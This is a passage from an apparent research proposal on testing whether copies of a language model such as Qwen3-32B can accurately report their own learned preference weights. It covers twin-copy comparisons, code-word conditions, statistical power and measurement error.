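| The copy's own choices, code word present | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| A twin's choices, code word present | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Training weights, code word absent | 0.50 | 0 | 0.27 |
| New weights, after later training | 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Original weights, after later training | 0.50 | 0 | 0.27 |

The first row can't distinguish between the explanations, but a low value there would mean the copies had not learned to report at all, and the rest of the experiment would be uninformative.

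Different errors affect different rows. Shared priors could raise the correlation with a copy's own choices, but they are very unlikely to make a report match random numbers, so they don't bias the last three rows. If the code word retrieved descriptions, this would make the fourth row misleading but would not bias the comparison between twins. If the later choices changed the descriptions, only the last two rows would be affected.

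A stored description could still produce every result in the self-access column, but only if it included the chance effects of one copy's training, disappeared without the code word and changed with the later choices. Each is possible, but learned self-description doesn't require any of them, so finding all three would be much stronger evidence for self-access than finding any one alone.

As in the simpler twin comparison, a single stored item that affects both choices and reports would produce nearly the same numbers as self-access. Researchers would still have to block the item's effect on choices to tell the two apart.

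Researchers should test the copies every few hundred steps during the later training to see whether reports of the new weights change at the same steps as the choices. If they did, a common source would be more likely. If the reports lagged behind the choices, as Qwen3-32B's first accurate reports did, either explanation could account for the delay.

#### How many characters are enough

For independent observations, the standard error of a correlation r is about (1 − r²) / √n. With 500 weights and a correlation of 0.40, this gives 0.84 / 22.4, or about 0.04.

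The five weights for one character are not quite independent, because Atkinson's team rescale them together and estimate all five from the same choices. The usual correction multiplies the squared standard error by 1 + 4ρ, where ρ is the correlation between errors for the same character.

| Similarity of errors within a character (ρ) | Standard error of a correlation of 0.40 | Standard error of the gap between own and twin |
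|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.038 | 0.034 |
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.046 |
| 1 | 0.084 | 0.076 |

The last row is the worst case, where 500 weights provide only as much information as 100 observations. Even there, the predicted gap of 0.225 under self-access is about three times its standard error. The test after later training uses only 50 characters, which gives a standard error of 0.06 to 0.14 for a correlation near zero. This test can distinguish 0 from 0.50, but in the worst case it could only barely distinguish 0 from 0.27.

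A real model may produce a much smaller gap between twins. Qwen3-32B learned its preferences well, with a correlation of 0.92 between training weights and choices. If its copies shared half of their departures from the training weights, their true weights would also correlate at about 0.92, and complete self-access would give a gap of only about 0.06. Chance is still not the main difficulty, because correlations this high have small standard errors, about 0.01 to 0.02 here.

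Measurement is harder. Lawlor and colleagues warn that errors in measuring an exposure do more damage in comparisons between siblings than between unrelated people, because the siblings' real differences are smaller. The same applies to twin models. If the estimated weights correlate with the true ones at 0.95, only about 42% of the variation in the measured difference between two copies would be real. If the noise shrinks in proportion to the number of choices, using ten times as many choices would raise that share to about 88%.

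Atkinson's team estimated each character's weights from 16 choices, using the probability the model gave each option rather than only its pick. With 160 choices and the team's usual 24 reports per character, testing five copies with and without the code word, before and after the later training, would require 320,000 one-word answers and 48,000 reports. That is a lot to generate through a chat service, but manageable for a model of this size on local hardware.

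Researchers should also use separate characters to settle the training setup before the experiment begins. Atkinson's team chose their Qwen3-32B settings from 15 random combinations, partly by how accurately the model reported its preferences, which was a reasonable way to produce a model that reports well. But if researchers in the combined experiment chose settings or discarded copies using the same correlation they later test, they would favor runs in which a copy's reports happened to match its own choices.
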